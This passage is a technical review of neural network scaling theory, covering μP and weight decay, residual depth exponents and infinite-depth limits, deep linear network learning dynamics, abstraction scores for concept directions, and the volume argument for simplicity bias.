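*Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the usual explanation of μP. In its experiments on language models of up to about a billion parameters, μP's assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. For most of training, weight decay kept the rate of feature change the same across widths.

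AdamW usually multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of weight decay. When μP divides η by 16, the engineer can either leave λ alone or multiply it by 16 to keep ηλ the same, which is called independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay.

To explain why, they write the relative change in a layer's output as

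‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (alignment ratio) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

Here Y is the layer's output, and the alignment ratio compares how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs to how well the weights do. Under μP's assumption, this ratio grows as √n at the start of training, which makes it 16 at a width of 256 and 64 at a width of 4,096. The relative change in the weights must therefore be four times smaller in the wider network, as it was in the worked example.

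But the measured ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the relative change in the weights should be the same in both networks. Weight decay eventually balances the growth of the weights, and their relative change then settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). Independent weight decay keeps ηλ constant, so it cancels μP's correction just when the correction is no longer needed.

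Large batches help explain why the ratio falls. μP's derivation considers how an update from one example affects that same example. In a batch of B examples, the updates from the other B − 1 also affect it. If the examples are unrelated, these effects have random signs and add up to about √(B/n) times the example's effect on itself, where n is the network's width. Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens, so the interference would be 16 times the direct effect at a width of 4,096 and 64 times at a width of 256. Early in training, the examples tend to push the weights in similar directions, so the original assumption works better.

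In this account, μP helps in practice mainly by making early updates smaller in wide networks, an effect that fades as weight decay starts to determine the size of the updates. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced the benefit without μP by raising the learning rate exponentially at the start of training, which worked better than a longer linear increase. Their residual networks trained on ImageNet did not need this extra warm-up.

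These results seem to conflict with those of Haas and colleagues, who found that alignment barely depended on width even after about 2,000 batches, but the two groups measured different things. Kosson and colleagues measured the size of single updates by summing the squares of all the entries, while Haas and colleagues measured the total change since the start of training using the spectral norm. An update that spreads over many directions can have a large sum of squares but a modest spectral norm, so it may look poorly aligned by one measure and well aligned by the other. Both findings could be correct, but it is unclear which measure better predicts how a network's features will change.

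The choice of weight decay can matter as much as μP when we compare networks of different widths. If the engineer in the example leaves λ unchanged, then late in training the features of the 4,096-unit network will change about four times more slowly, relative to their size, than those of the 256-unit network. If the wide network then relies more on colour, slower feature learning could be the cause, even though both networks followed the μP table.

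## How can a network be deepened without changing what it learns?

A residual network approaches a well-defined limit as it gets deeper when the depth exponent p is 1/2 or 1, the two popular choices. But networks learn differently in the two limits, so what a deep network tends to learn may depend on which exponent the engineer chose.

### What the depth exponent controls

A network of L residual blocks updates its running total h by

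h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−p) F_l(h_l),

where F_l is the function that block l computes. Suppose L is 100 and each untrained block outputs a vector of typical size 1 in a random direction. With no multiplier, the 100 outputs would add about √100, or 10, to the running total. With p = 1/2, the multiplier is 0.1 and they add about 1. With p = 1, the multiplier is 0.01 and they add only about 0.1, so the untrained network passes its input through almost unchanged.

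*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) derives a limit for transformers at every p from 1/2 to 1. The random initial contribution remains at infinite depth only when p is 1/2.

Training changes the blocks in related ways, so their changes mostly add up instead of cancelling. For the final total to change by about 1, each of the 100 blocks has to change its contribution by about 0.01. The block's own output then changes by about 1 with p = 1, which is as large as its initial size, but by only about 0.1 with p = 1/2.

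Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, use a block with two weights to show what follows from this. The block computes F(h) = w₂w₁h. If both weights start at 1 and each changes by δ, the output changes by

(2δ + δ²)h.

The first term is linear in the weight changes, and the second comes from the product of the two changes. To keep the total change stable, δ has to be about L^(p−1).

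| | δ | Linear term | Product term | Product as a share of linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, L = 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5% |
| p = 1/2, L = 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| p = 1, any L | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

When p is below 1, the product term shrinks as the network deepens, and each block approaches its linearization, the first-order approximation that also describes the lazy regime. When p = 1, each block can fully change its own features at any depth.

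At p = 1/2, only the learning inside each block becomes linear. The network as a whole is not lazy, because its running total still changes by a full-sized amount and training the earlier blocks changes the inputs to the later ones.

The learning rate has to follow the same rule. With Adam, the rate for the weights inside the blocks should scale as L^(p−1), so it falls as 1/√L when p = 1/2 and stays constant when p = 1.

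### The argument for p = 1/2

μP on its own does not keep the best learning rate the same as a network gets deeper. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, combined it with p = 1/2, and the best rate then transferred across both width and depth. This worked for convolutional networks and for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Normalization layers, which rescale the hidden values, gave some of the same benefit in convolutional networks, but less consistently. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a simpler model, where hidden activity diverged with depth unless the multiplier shrank as 1/√L.

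Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, named this rule depth-μP and argued that it is the best one for blocks with a single layer. They considered multipliers that scale as L^(−p) and weight updates that scale as L^(−γ). The network can learn something without exploding only if p is at least 1/2 and p + γ equals 1. If p is above 1, the updates grow with depth and the hidden values explode during training, so p must lie between 1/2 and 1.

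Yang and colleagues used feature diversity to choose within that range. Feature diversity measures how much the running total differs between nearby blocks. Between two points separated by a small fraction ε of the network's depth, the difference is about √ε at p = 1/2 and about ε at larger values of p. When ε is 1%, these differences are about 0.1 and 0.01. Yang and colleagues argue that when p is larger, neighbouring layers are so similar that the network wastes parameters.

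Their experiments on CIFAR-10, using networks of 8 to 1,024 one-layer blocks, supported this. At p = 1/2, the best learning rate settled near 0.001 from 64 blocks onward, and training loss kept falling with depth. At p = 1, the best learning rate rose with depth, and training loss was higher.

Blocks with two layers were a problem even at p = 1/2, because the best settings shifted with depth. In a network with two such blocks, doubling the learning rate while dividing the block multiplier by four left performance about the same, as expected if the changes in the two layers multiply each other. With 1,024 blocks, the multiplier had to be divided by only two, which suggests that the changes add instead.

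Transformer blocks also have more than one layer, so Yang and colleagues doubted that any choice of multiplier and learning rate would transfer reliably across depth. In their language-model test, the best learning rate hardly depended on depth midway through training, but by the end it scaled roughly as 1/√L. They concluded that p = 1/2 could be useful in practice but was likely to be brittle.

### The argument for p = 1

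Dey and colleagues found the reliable transfer that Yang and colleagues had doubted, but only at p = 1. They call the p = 1 rule CompleteP, for "complete feature learning", because no layer becomes linear in its weights as the network grows.

They first trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same across depths only at p = 1. They then trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most compute-efficient amount. The learning rate mattered much less here, but p = 1 still gave the lowest losses when they reused the settings from the two-layer model.

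Their explanation is that the best settings for a shallow model depend on both the linear and the product terms. If the product terms fade with depth, those settings no longer suit the deeper model.

Dey and colleagues also compared models of different shapes, with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters. The table shows the validation loss of the largest models, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

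| | Width 1,984, 32 layers | Width 832, 179 layers | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth multiplier | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| p = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| p = 1 | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

With the best shape, which had 32 layers, p = 1 took 11.8% less training compute than μP, and at 179 layers it took 34.4% less. At the same two depths, p = 1/2 took 19.6% and 23.7% more compute than μP. These percentages depend on a curve fitted to only three model sizes, but the ranking by loss does not. When models with 50 and 300 million parameters (not counting embeddings) were trained on ten times as much data per parameter, p = 1 still gave the lowest loss.

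### Why do the experiments disagree?

In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the failure at p = 1/2. In their transformers, the best learning rate transferred across depth at both exponents, and the largest model had a slightly lower loss at p = 1/2. They had added a normalization step inside the attention layers, which made training more stable, but transfer did not break down when they removed it.

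They also found mistakes in how Dey and colleagues scaled ε, a small constant that stops AdamW from dividing by zero. Dey and colleagues have since corrected their rules and code. It is unclear whether the mistakes explain the different results.

The optimizer matters too. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) tested three ways of scaling residual blocks and found that the best learning rate with its optimizer was about the same for all three. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) extended the p = 1 rule to optimizers that adjust whole weight matrices, and found that it worked from 3 to 192 layers.

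Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, trace much of the dispute to the number of layers in a block. Take a block with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and multiplier m. They require each kind of weight change to contribute about 1/L to the running total:

m‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖ ≈ m‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ ≈ m‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ ≈ 1/L.

The third expression can match the first only if ΔW₁ is about as large as W₁, and the second only if ΔW₂ is about as large as W₂. So m‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ must also be about 1/L. With initial weights of the usual size, this gives m = 1/L, or p = 1. A one-layer block has no product term, so both p = 1/2 and p = 1 are allowed, and choosing between them requires another criterion, such as feature diversity.

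This explains why Yang and colleagues could favour p = 1/2 for one-layer blocks while Dey and colleagues favoured p = 1 for transformers. When Zheng and colleagues tested language models similar to GPT-2, p = 1 gave stable training and reliable transfer, while p = 1/2 often did not. However, their account does not explain why Mlodozeniec and colleagues got good transfer at p = 1/2 in transformers. Requiring the product term to stay large is also a choice about how a network should learn, and it doesn't guarantee better features.

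Another open question is how much the blocks' contributions point in the same direction. *Loop-μP* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which run the same layers several times. After training, the contributions of repeated passes pointed in similar directions, while in an ordinary 48-layer model each layer's contribution aligned mainly with those of nearby layers. For distinct layers, it may therefore be too simple to treat the contributions as either a random sum or fully aligned. Loop-μP divides each contribution by the number of passes but keeps p = 1/2 for distinct layers. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) argues that repeated passes also link the distinct layers to each other, which may require a larger p for those layers.

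### How can depth replace width?

With p = 1, a deep enough residual network behaves as if it were infinitely wide, even if each block is narrow. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved this for networks in which each of the L blocks adds the outputs of M units, divided by LM. After a fixed number of gradient descent steps, the difference between the network and its infinite limit is, with high probability, at most of order

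1/L + 1/√(LM).

The first term arises because the network approximates a smooth path with L separate steps, and the second comes from the random initial weights. The running total changes so little from one block to the next that many consecutive blocks act on nearly the same input. Averaging over those blocks is then much like averaging over more units in a single block, so the product LM acts as the network's effective width. The proof also shows that the units stay nearly independent during training, so the averaging keeps working.

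Chizat tested the formula on a toy problem with ten training examples. After 100 steps, the error was close to 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), where L is the number of blocks and M is the number of units per block. With 100 blocks, this gives an error of about 0.024 for one unit per block and 0.004 for 100. With 10,000 blocks of one unit each, it gives about 0.002. Earlier proofs had required both the number of blocks and the number of units per block to go to infinity.

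The theorem distinguishes two limits by a factor α that multiplies every block. If α stays at 1, the features inside each block change by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network grows, as in CompleteP. If α grows with the size of the network, but more slowly than √(LM), each block approaches its linearization. Chizat calls this the lazy ODE regime, after the ordinary differential equation that describes how the running total changes with depth. The p = 1/2 rule corresponds to α of about √(LM), where the blocks should still be close to their linearizations but the randomness of the initial weights no longer averages out.

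Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) proved in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that training also converges to a limit at p = 1/2, for one-layer blocks and under some technical conditions. The error from finite depth is again of order 1/L. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks still approached the limit at about the predicted rate after 30 passes through the data.

In practice, engineers also increase D, the number of values in the running total. Chizat shows that the error for blocks with two layers is then of order

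1/L + √(D/(LM)).

If M and D grow together, as they usually do in transformers, the second term is about 1/√L, so it shrinks as the network gets deeper but not as it gets wider.

Chizat's analysis also partly resolves the worry about feature diversity. When the blocks' output weights start at the largest size that still allows full learning within each block, two units that start with the same input weights usually develop differently. If the output weights start much smaller, they remain duplicates. Yang and colleagues, however, were concerned with diversity between neighbouring layers rather than between units.

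Two further papers extend the theorem to networks in which D also goes to infinity. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) proves that this adds an error of order 1/√D. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, published by the same researchers in November 2026, shows that training in the limit is gradient descent on an infinitely deep network with normally distributed initial weights. The added error is smaller when a few directions account for most of the variation in the data. The paper also removes an earlier requirement that M grow at least in proportion to D, using an argument that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found from a single prompt. D now only needs to be much smaller than LM.

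These theorems apply to a fixed number of training steps, and they don't show which limit learns more useful features. Chaintron and colleagues prefer the name "maximal local updates" for the p = 1 regime partly because that name doesn't imply anything about the quality of the features.

### Comparing shallow and deep networks

Dey and colleagues' measurements show how the effect of a scaling rule can be mistaken for an effect of depth. Under μP, the 179-layer model's loss was 0.084 higher than that of a wider, 32-layer model with about the same number of parameters. With p = 1, the difference was 0.044, so nearly half of the gap under μP came from the scaling rule.

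The same thing could happen when researchers compare what networks prefer to learn. Suppose someone trains residual networks with 8 and 128 blocks on red squares and blue circles, and the deeper one labels red circles by colour more often. With no depth multiplier, the cause may be a badly tuned learning rate in the deeper network. With p = 1/2, the product term in each two-layer block is four times smaller, relative to the linear term, in the deeper network. If recognizing shape depends on that kind of nonlinear learning, the exponent could make the deeper network rely more on colour.

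Choosing p = 1 removes this difference, but the blocks' combined random contribution at initialization then falls by a factor of four, from about 0.35 to 0.09. Neither exponent keeps both quantities the same, so a comparison at one value of p cannot isolate the effect of depth.

A better experiment would train networks of several depths at both exponents, tune the learning rate at each depth, and stop all of them at the same training loss. Depth itself would be the more likely cause if reliance on colour rose with depth at both exponents, while a rise at only one would point to the scaling rule. Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks relied more on an easy shortcut would be a good one to test this way.

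Simon and colleagues base their claim about transformers in the two limits on work by Dey and colleagues, who measured loss, accuracy on standard tasks and how well training settings transfer. Those results don't show whether the two limits also favour different cues.

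## When does training produce abstract concept directions?

The abstraction score A is 1 when a network encodes shape in the same direction for red and blue objects. Theorists can calculate this score exactly throughout training in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity. In these networks, the final score depends on how the inputs and training targets are organized. Extra layers raise the score only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and width doesn't appear in the formula for the final score.

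### Strong patterns come first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Training it is more complicated than training a single matrix, because the effect of changing one matrix depends on all the others. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics exactly for a simple case.

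They split the relation between inputs and targets into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs one direction in the inputs with one direction in the targets, and its strength σ measures how closely the two vary together. If the inputs vary equally in every direction and the initial weights don't mix the patterns, the network learns each pattern independently. With one hidden layer, the amount u of a pattern that the network has learned follows

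du/dt = 2u(σ − u),

in units of time set by the learning rate. The factor σ − u is the remaining error. The factor u appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights in the other layer, which start out small. Learning is therefore very slow at first, then fast, and then levels off as u approaches σ. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/σ.

Suppose colour has strength 2 and shape has strength 1, and both start at u = 0.001. By the time the network has learned half of the colour pattern, it has learned only 4% of the shape pattern. Without a hidden layer, the equation would be du/dt = σ − u, and the network would reach the halfway point for both patterns at the same time.

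Smaller initial weights increase colour's lead over shape, as in the diagonal linear network. If both patterns start at 0.000001, the network has learned 0.14% of shape by the time it has learned half of colour.

More layers have a similar effect. With D weight matrices, the equation becomes

du/dt = D · u^(2 − 2/D) · (σ − u).

The power of u is 1 for two matrices and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as D grows. When the power is above 1, a pattern that is already ahead also grows at a higher percentage rate. Solving the equation for the same two patterns, both starting at 0.001, gives:

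| Weight matrices | Shape learned when colour is half learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.65% |
| Infinitely many | 0.2% |

This could help explain why Hermann and colleagues' deeper networks relied more on a strong shortcut, though those networks were nonlinear. In simulations with one hidden layer, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly well. A nonlinear network trained on the same data behaved similarly, but they caution that this similarity probably depends on the task.

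### When the order changes the final solution

If the data determine every pattern, a network that trains for long enough learns them all, and the order in which it learns them matters only if training stops early. The order can change the final solution when the data don't determine every pattern, as in Woodworth and colleagues' task of filling in the missing entries of a table. The rank of a table is the number of separate patterns needed to build it. A network that learns strong patterns first may fit all the known entries before it has learned many patterns, and so end with a table of low rank.

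Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found that adding layers strengthens this tendency and often fills in the missing entries more accurately. The survey *Deep matrix factorizations* (2020) adds that the result depends on how many entries are known. When enough are known, networks of any depth tend toward the solution whose pattern strengths have the smallest sum. When fewer are known, deeper networks tend to find a table with fewer strong patterns, even though its pattern strengths have a larger sum. Based on results like this, Arora and colleagues argue that there may be no simple measure of size that fully describes what gradient descent prefers.

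Simon and colleagues report that noisier mini-batches and an explicit penalty on large weights also strengthen the preference for a few strong patterns. Small initial weights do not always produce this preference, because training can still be lazy when the layers' weights start at very different sizes, as Kunin and colleagues showed for a single hidden unit. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extended the exact solutions to unbalanced two-layer networks with several hidden units and outputs.

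### Signal and interaction

The same competition between patterns determines whether a concept gets a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues worked this out for two concepts, such as shape and colour. As before, s is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average hidden activity for each combination can always be written as

h(s, c) = h₀ + s·h_S + c·h_C + s·c·h_SC.

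The vector h_S, called the signal, is the part of the shape encoding that is the same for both colours. The vector h_SC is the interaction between shape and colour. Its multiplier s·c is +1 for red squares and blue circles, and −1 for red circles and blue squares.

Subtracting the circle average from the square average gives 2(h_S + h_SC) for red objects and 2(h_S − h_SC) for blue ones. If h_S and h_SC are at right angles, the cosine between these two directions is

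A = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖h_SC‖² / ‖h_S‖².

For example, if the signal has length 2 and the interaction has length 1, the two directions are proportional to (2, 1) and (2, −1). Then ν is 0.25 and A is 0.6. With no interaction, A is 1. If the interaction is as strong as the signal, A is 0. If it is stronger, A is negative, so a shape classifier trained on red objects would do worse than chance on blue ones.

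The inputs and targets have their own ratios, ν_x and ν_y. If the targets give shape and colour as two separate labels, ν_y is 0. If the targets give each of the four combinations its own unrelated category, ν_y is 1, because changing "red circle" to "red square" affects different outputs than changing "blue circle" to "blue square". Both kinds of target contain the same information about shape, but only the first encodes it abstractly.

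### Where the score settles

Yang and colleagues first solve a linear network with one hidden layer. They assume that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden features, subject to a penalty on large output weights. Let λ be the strength of a pattern in the hidden layer, measured as a squared length, so that ν is λ for the interaction divided by λ for the signal. Then

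dλ/dt = 2γ λ_x λ_y λ / (1 + γλ)²,

where λ_x and λ_y are the pattern's strengths in the inputs and targets, and γ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

While γλ is small, the pattern grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λ_x λ_y. When γλ is large, the output weights already fit the targets well and growth slows down. The strength λ then grows only as the square root of λ_x λ_y t. The ratio of interaction to signal therefore settles at √(ν_x ν_y), and the final score is

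A = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

The score reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, the final score is 0.33. The initial weights don't affect the final score, as long as neither pattern starts at exactly zero.

Earlier theory had predicted that concept directions become perfectly parallel. According to Yang and colleagues, Jiang and co-authors proved in 2024 that gradient descent eventually makes them perfectly parallel in a simplified setting meant to represent language models. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) proved that the last layer is perfectly abstract when the loss is as low as possible, for any number of concepts. The new formula gives the same result when the targets label each concept separately. It also covers targets that mix concepts, and usually gives a lower score for them.

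### Why abstraction can be nearly perfect for a while

If ν_x ν_y is less than 1, the signal at first grows exponentially faster than the interaction. If a hidden layer's score starts below its final value, it then rises above that value, because the interaction is still too small to matter. The score falls as the interaction catches up.

Smaller initial weights make this peak higher. The table gives solutions for ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, with a hidden layer that starts at A = 0.

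| Initial signal strength (γλ) | Highest A | Final A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

As the initial strength approaches zero, the highest score approaches 1, and the time it stays near 1 grows as log(1/initial strength). In the example, one unit of time is how long the signal takes to grow 2.7-fold at the start of training. With an initial strength of 0.001, A passes 0.9 after about 4 units and stays above it until about 23. With an initial strength of 0.000001, A passes 0.9 at about the same time but stays above it until about 55.

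A training run could easily end during this period, and the network's abstraction would then seem permanent. Two networks trained on the same data for the same time could also have very different scores just because one started with smaller weights.

### What extra layers add

For a linear network with L hidden layers, the final score of the last hidden layer follows

arctanh A = (arctanh A_x + L · arctanh A_y) / (L + 1),

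where A_x and A_y are the scores of the inputs and targets. The function arctanh A equals ½ ln(1/ν), so the formula averages the logarithms of the two ratios. It counts the inputs once and the targets L times.

Suppose A_x is 0 and A_y is 0.6. Since arctanh 0.6 is 0.693, four hidden layers give 0.693 × 4/5 = 0.555, which corresponds to a score of 0.50. The table compares this case with two others.

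| Input score | Target score | 1 hidden layer | 4 hidden layers | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Adding layers moves the last hidden layer closer to the targets, so it helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the targets are less abstract, each extra layer makes the concept directions less parallel. Even when depth helps, the last hidden layer never becomes more abstract than the targets.

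Within one network, the score changes steadily from layer to layer. In the first row of the table, the four hidden layers end at 0.14, 0.27, 0.39 and 0.50. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't fit this pattern, because it shared the most features between languages in its middle layers and fewer near the output. Feature overlap is a different measure from A, but a theory that places every layer between the inputs and the targets can't produce a peak in the middle.

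### Common nonlinearities weaken abstraction

Each hidden layer of a nonlinear network has two abstraction scores (A), one for the units' weighted sums and one for their outputs after the nonlinearity. Yang and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide layers, the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve) and the family of nonlinearities that includes ReLU multiply A by a factor between 0 and 1, so they can't increase a positive A.

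ReLU can lower the score considerably. Suppose the weighted sums encode shape and colour completely separately and with equal strength, so that A is 1, and that they average to zero across the four combinations. The ReLU formula then gives the units' outputs a score of 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47. The score falls because a ReLU unit that adds a shape term to a colour term is off whenever the total is negative, so its response to shape depends on the colour, which is an interaction.

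The choice of nonlinearity also affects the weighted sums the network learns, to which the nonlinearity is then applied. With the error function, their final score is close to a linear network's, while with ReLU it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. For example, if the targets have no interaction, a linear network always reaches A = 1. When the shape and colour signals are equally strong, a ReLU network reaches 1 only if the input score is at least 0, and its score approaches −1 as the interaction increasingly dominates the inputs.

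This second effect doesn't always lower the score. In one example, with ν_x = 0.6 and ν_y = 0.1, a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them) gives a final score of 0.65 before the nonlinearity, compared with 0.61 from the linear formula. These results cover networks with one hidden layer. Nobody has derived the depth law for deep ReLU networks, so the evidence for it in those networks is experimental.

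### How well do the predictions hold up?

The closest test used small residual networks and images from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-drawn objects in a simple room. The objects were red or blue cubes and spheres. Their size and orientation, and the colours of the floor and walls, varied at random. Yang and colleagues built targets with a chosen ν_y and trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

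As predicted, the highest score during training fell as the variance of the initial weights increased from 0.03 to 30. In a separate experiment with ν_y = 0.25, the final score rose as the number of residual blocks increased from 2 to 8. It also rose from layer to layer within the eight-block networks. The agreement is encouraging because these networks did not meet most of the theory's assumptions, but it covers only the direction of each effect, not its size.

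The depth experiment also has two limitations. It used a single value of ν_y, so it didn't test whether depth lowers the score when the targets are less abstract than the inputs. It also used the same learning rate, initial weight variance and number of passes through the data for every network. Since the best learning rate can change with depth, some of the increase in the score could come from the deeper networks being better tuned or further along in training.

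Yang and colleagues tested the effect of nonlinearities in pretrained models by removing one at a time. They replaced the GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a linear function in one block and measured A just after it. In DINOv3, a 24-block image model from Meta, this raised or preserved the shape score in every layer. In the unmodified model, the score also tended to rise from layer to layer, as the depth law predicts.

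The language experiment used a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word translations per pair, such as "water" and "agua". The score was the average cosine between the directions from each word to its translation. Removing the nonlinearity in the final block raised the score for all 18 pairs, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average.

The practical benefit was small. A linear classifier was trained to tell the two languages apart using half of the word pairs and tested on the rest. Its average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, which is less than one extra correct word per language pair, since each had only 80 test words. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for 17 language pairs and fell by one word for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

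Both experiments support the claim that nonlinearities weaken abstraction. But they used one size of each model, so they don't show whether larger models have more parallel directions. Even after the change, the average score in Gemma 4 was far below 1.

Recordings from macaque brains also agree with the depth prediction. Two concepts, whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs, had more parallel directions in a later area of the visual system than in an earlier one. The difference in score was about 0.68 for each concept, using the same number of recording sites in both areas. This is weak evidence about depth, though, because brain areas differ in many ways besides their position in the sequence.

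### Which assumptions matter most?

The assumption about the output weights amounts to letting them learn much faster than the hidden weights. When Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, in which both learn at the same rate, the abstraction scores differed early on but became close later. They conclude that the assumption works well for later training but not for the earliest stage. The predicted peak in abstraction is therefore less certain than the final value, though the residual networks' highest scores did depend on the initial weights as predicted.

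In the theory, the penalty on large weights applies only to the output layer, so the hidden features keep growing for as long as training continues. Weight decay on the hidden layers would stop this growth and might change the score's final value.

The depth law also assumes that every hidden layer amplifies a given pattern by the same amount. Training preserves this balance if the network starts with it. Ordinary random weights don't start exactly balanced, and residual blocks with different depth multipliers may depart from balance in different ways.

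More important for inductive bias, the theory of how a network organizes shape and colour assumes that all four combinations are equally common in the training data. It therefore doesn't explain which cue a network will use when trained only on red squares and blue circles, where shape and colour are perfectly correlated.

### Does width matter?

In the linear theory, width has no effect on the final score once the hidden layer has enough units to represent all the patterns. Saxe and colleagues point out that a linear network with too few hidden units ends up representing only the strongest patterns.

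Suppose the targets contain shape, colour and a weaker interaction between them, and the inputs vary equally in all three patterns. With two hidden units, the network would learn shape and colour but drop the interaction, so A would be 1. A third unit would let it learn the interaction too, making its concept directions less parallel and lowering A. *How Context Shapes Truth* suggested something similar for language models. In the linear example, this competition between patterns for hidden units ends at three units, but real models have many more patterns to represent, so it might continue at much larger widths.

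Width could also affect abstraction indirectly. The theory predicts that widening a network in a way that makes training lazier would lower the peak in abstraction but leave the final score unchanged. The residual networks in the 3dshapes experiments all had a width of 32, so they provide no evidence about this prediction.

### Does next-token prediction meet the condition?

The targets in next-token prediction are not designed to keep concepts separate. Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may be substantial for these targets, partly because each is a single token drawn from many possible continuations. They still expect the signal to grow faster than the interaction if the inputs are abstract enough to make A_x + A_y positive. Depth helps only under the stricter condition that A_y is greater than A_x. They did not measure either score for text.

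For positive and negative reviews in English and French, the next words might be "good", "bad", "bon" and "mauvais". Each combination of sentiment and language then has its own token, as four unrelated categories would, so the formula gives a target score of 0. The depth law predicts that adding layers moves the score toward 0.

The answer changes when the next token is the same in both languages. If the prompts are sums written out in English or French and the next token is a numeral, "4" or "5", the direction from one answer to the other is identical in both languages. The target score is therefore 1, and depth should make the hidden directions more parallel. Real text contains both kinds of example, and a model must fit them all with the same weights, so depth could help with some concepts and hurt with others.

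More data reduces the effect of random noise in individual tokens. This noise adds about equally to the signal and the interaction, which pushes ν_y toward 1. Suppose the true signal has strength 4, the true interaction has strength 1, and noise adds 4 to each. The target score is then 0.23 instead of 0.6. With 100 times as many examples, the noise is 100 times smaller relative to the true patterns, and the score rises to 0.59. More data could therefore make the targets more abstract without any change to the network, but only up to the score set by the true relation between text and next token.

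Yang and colleagues also conjecture that ReLU-like nonlinearities may suit next-token prediction because they make abstraction depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. If so, the organization of a language model's input text may matter more for the model's concept directions than the depth law implies.

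## Why might larger networks prefer simpler solutions?

A trained network may tend to compute a simple function because far more settings of its weights compute simple functions than complicated ones. This is the volume argument, and it could explain why large networks do well on new data even when they have enough parameters to memorize their training data. It has three premises:

1. Simple functions occupy more of parameter space, the set of all possible weight settings.
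2. Adding parameters increases the share of parameter space that simple functions occupy.
3. Training tends to end in large regions of parameter space, because they are easier to find.

The evidence is strongest that simple functions occupy more volume in parameter space than complex ones. There is much weaker evidence that adding parameters increases their share of that volume, which is the claim needed to compare networks of different sizes.

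### Volume in the shape-and-colour example

Take a linear classifier with one weight for colour, w_c, and one for shape, w_s, and let colour again enter at strength 2 and shape at strength 1. The classifier fits the red squares and blue circles if

2w_c + w_s > 0,

and it labels a red circle by colour if 2w_c − w_s > 0. If both weights come from the same bell curve, the pair is equally likely to point in any direction. The directions that fit the training data cover 180 degrees, and in 127 of those the classifier follows colour. A learner that picked a fitting pair at random would therefore use colour about 70% of the time and shape about 30%.

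Researchers call the mapping from weight settings to functions the parameter-function map. In this example, infinitely many settings produce only two functions that fit the data, and the colour rule has more than twice the volume of the other. Both rules are equally short to state, since each follows a single input. The colour rule has more volume only because its input is stronger.

Adding parameters doesn't always increase colour's share. Linear hidden layers with random weights would leave colour's share at 70%, however wide they were, because the combined weights would still be equally likely to point in any direction.

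### How do researchers measure simplicity?

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it in a chosen programming language. A very short program can produce a list of a million ones, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can produce a list of a million coin flips.

No algorithm can compute K for every object, so researchers use substitutes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the size of a compressed file, which gives an upper bound on K. Another substitute is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. In a small enough artificial language, researchers can also list all the short programs and look for the shortest one that gives the right output.

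### What do random networks compute?

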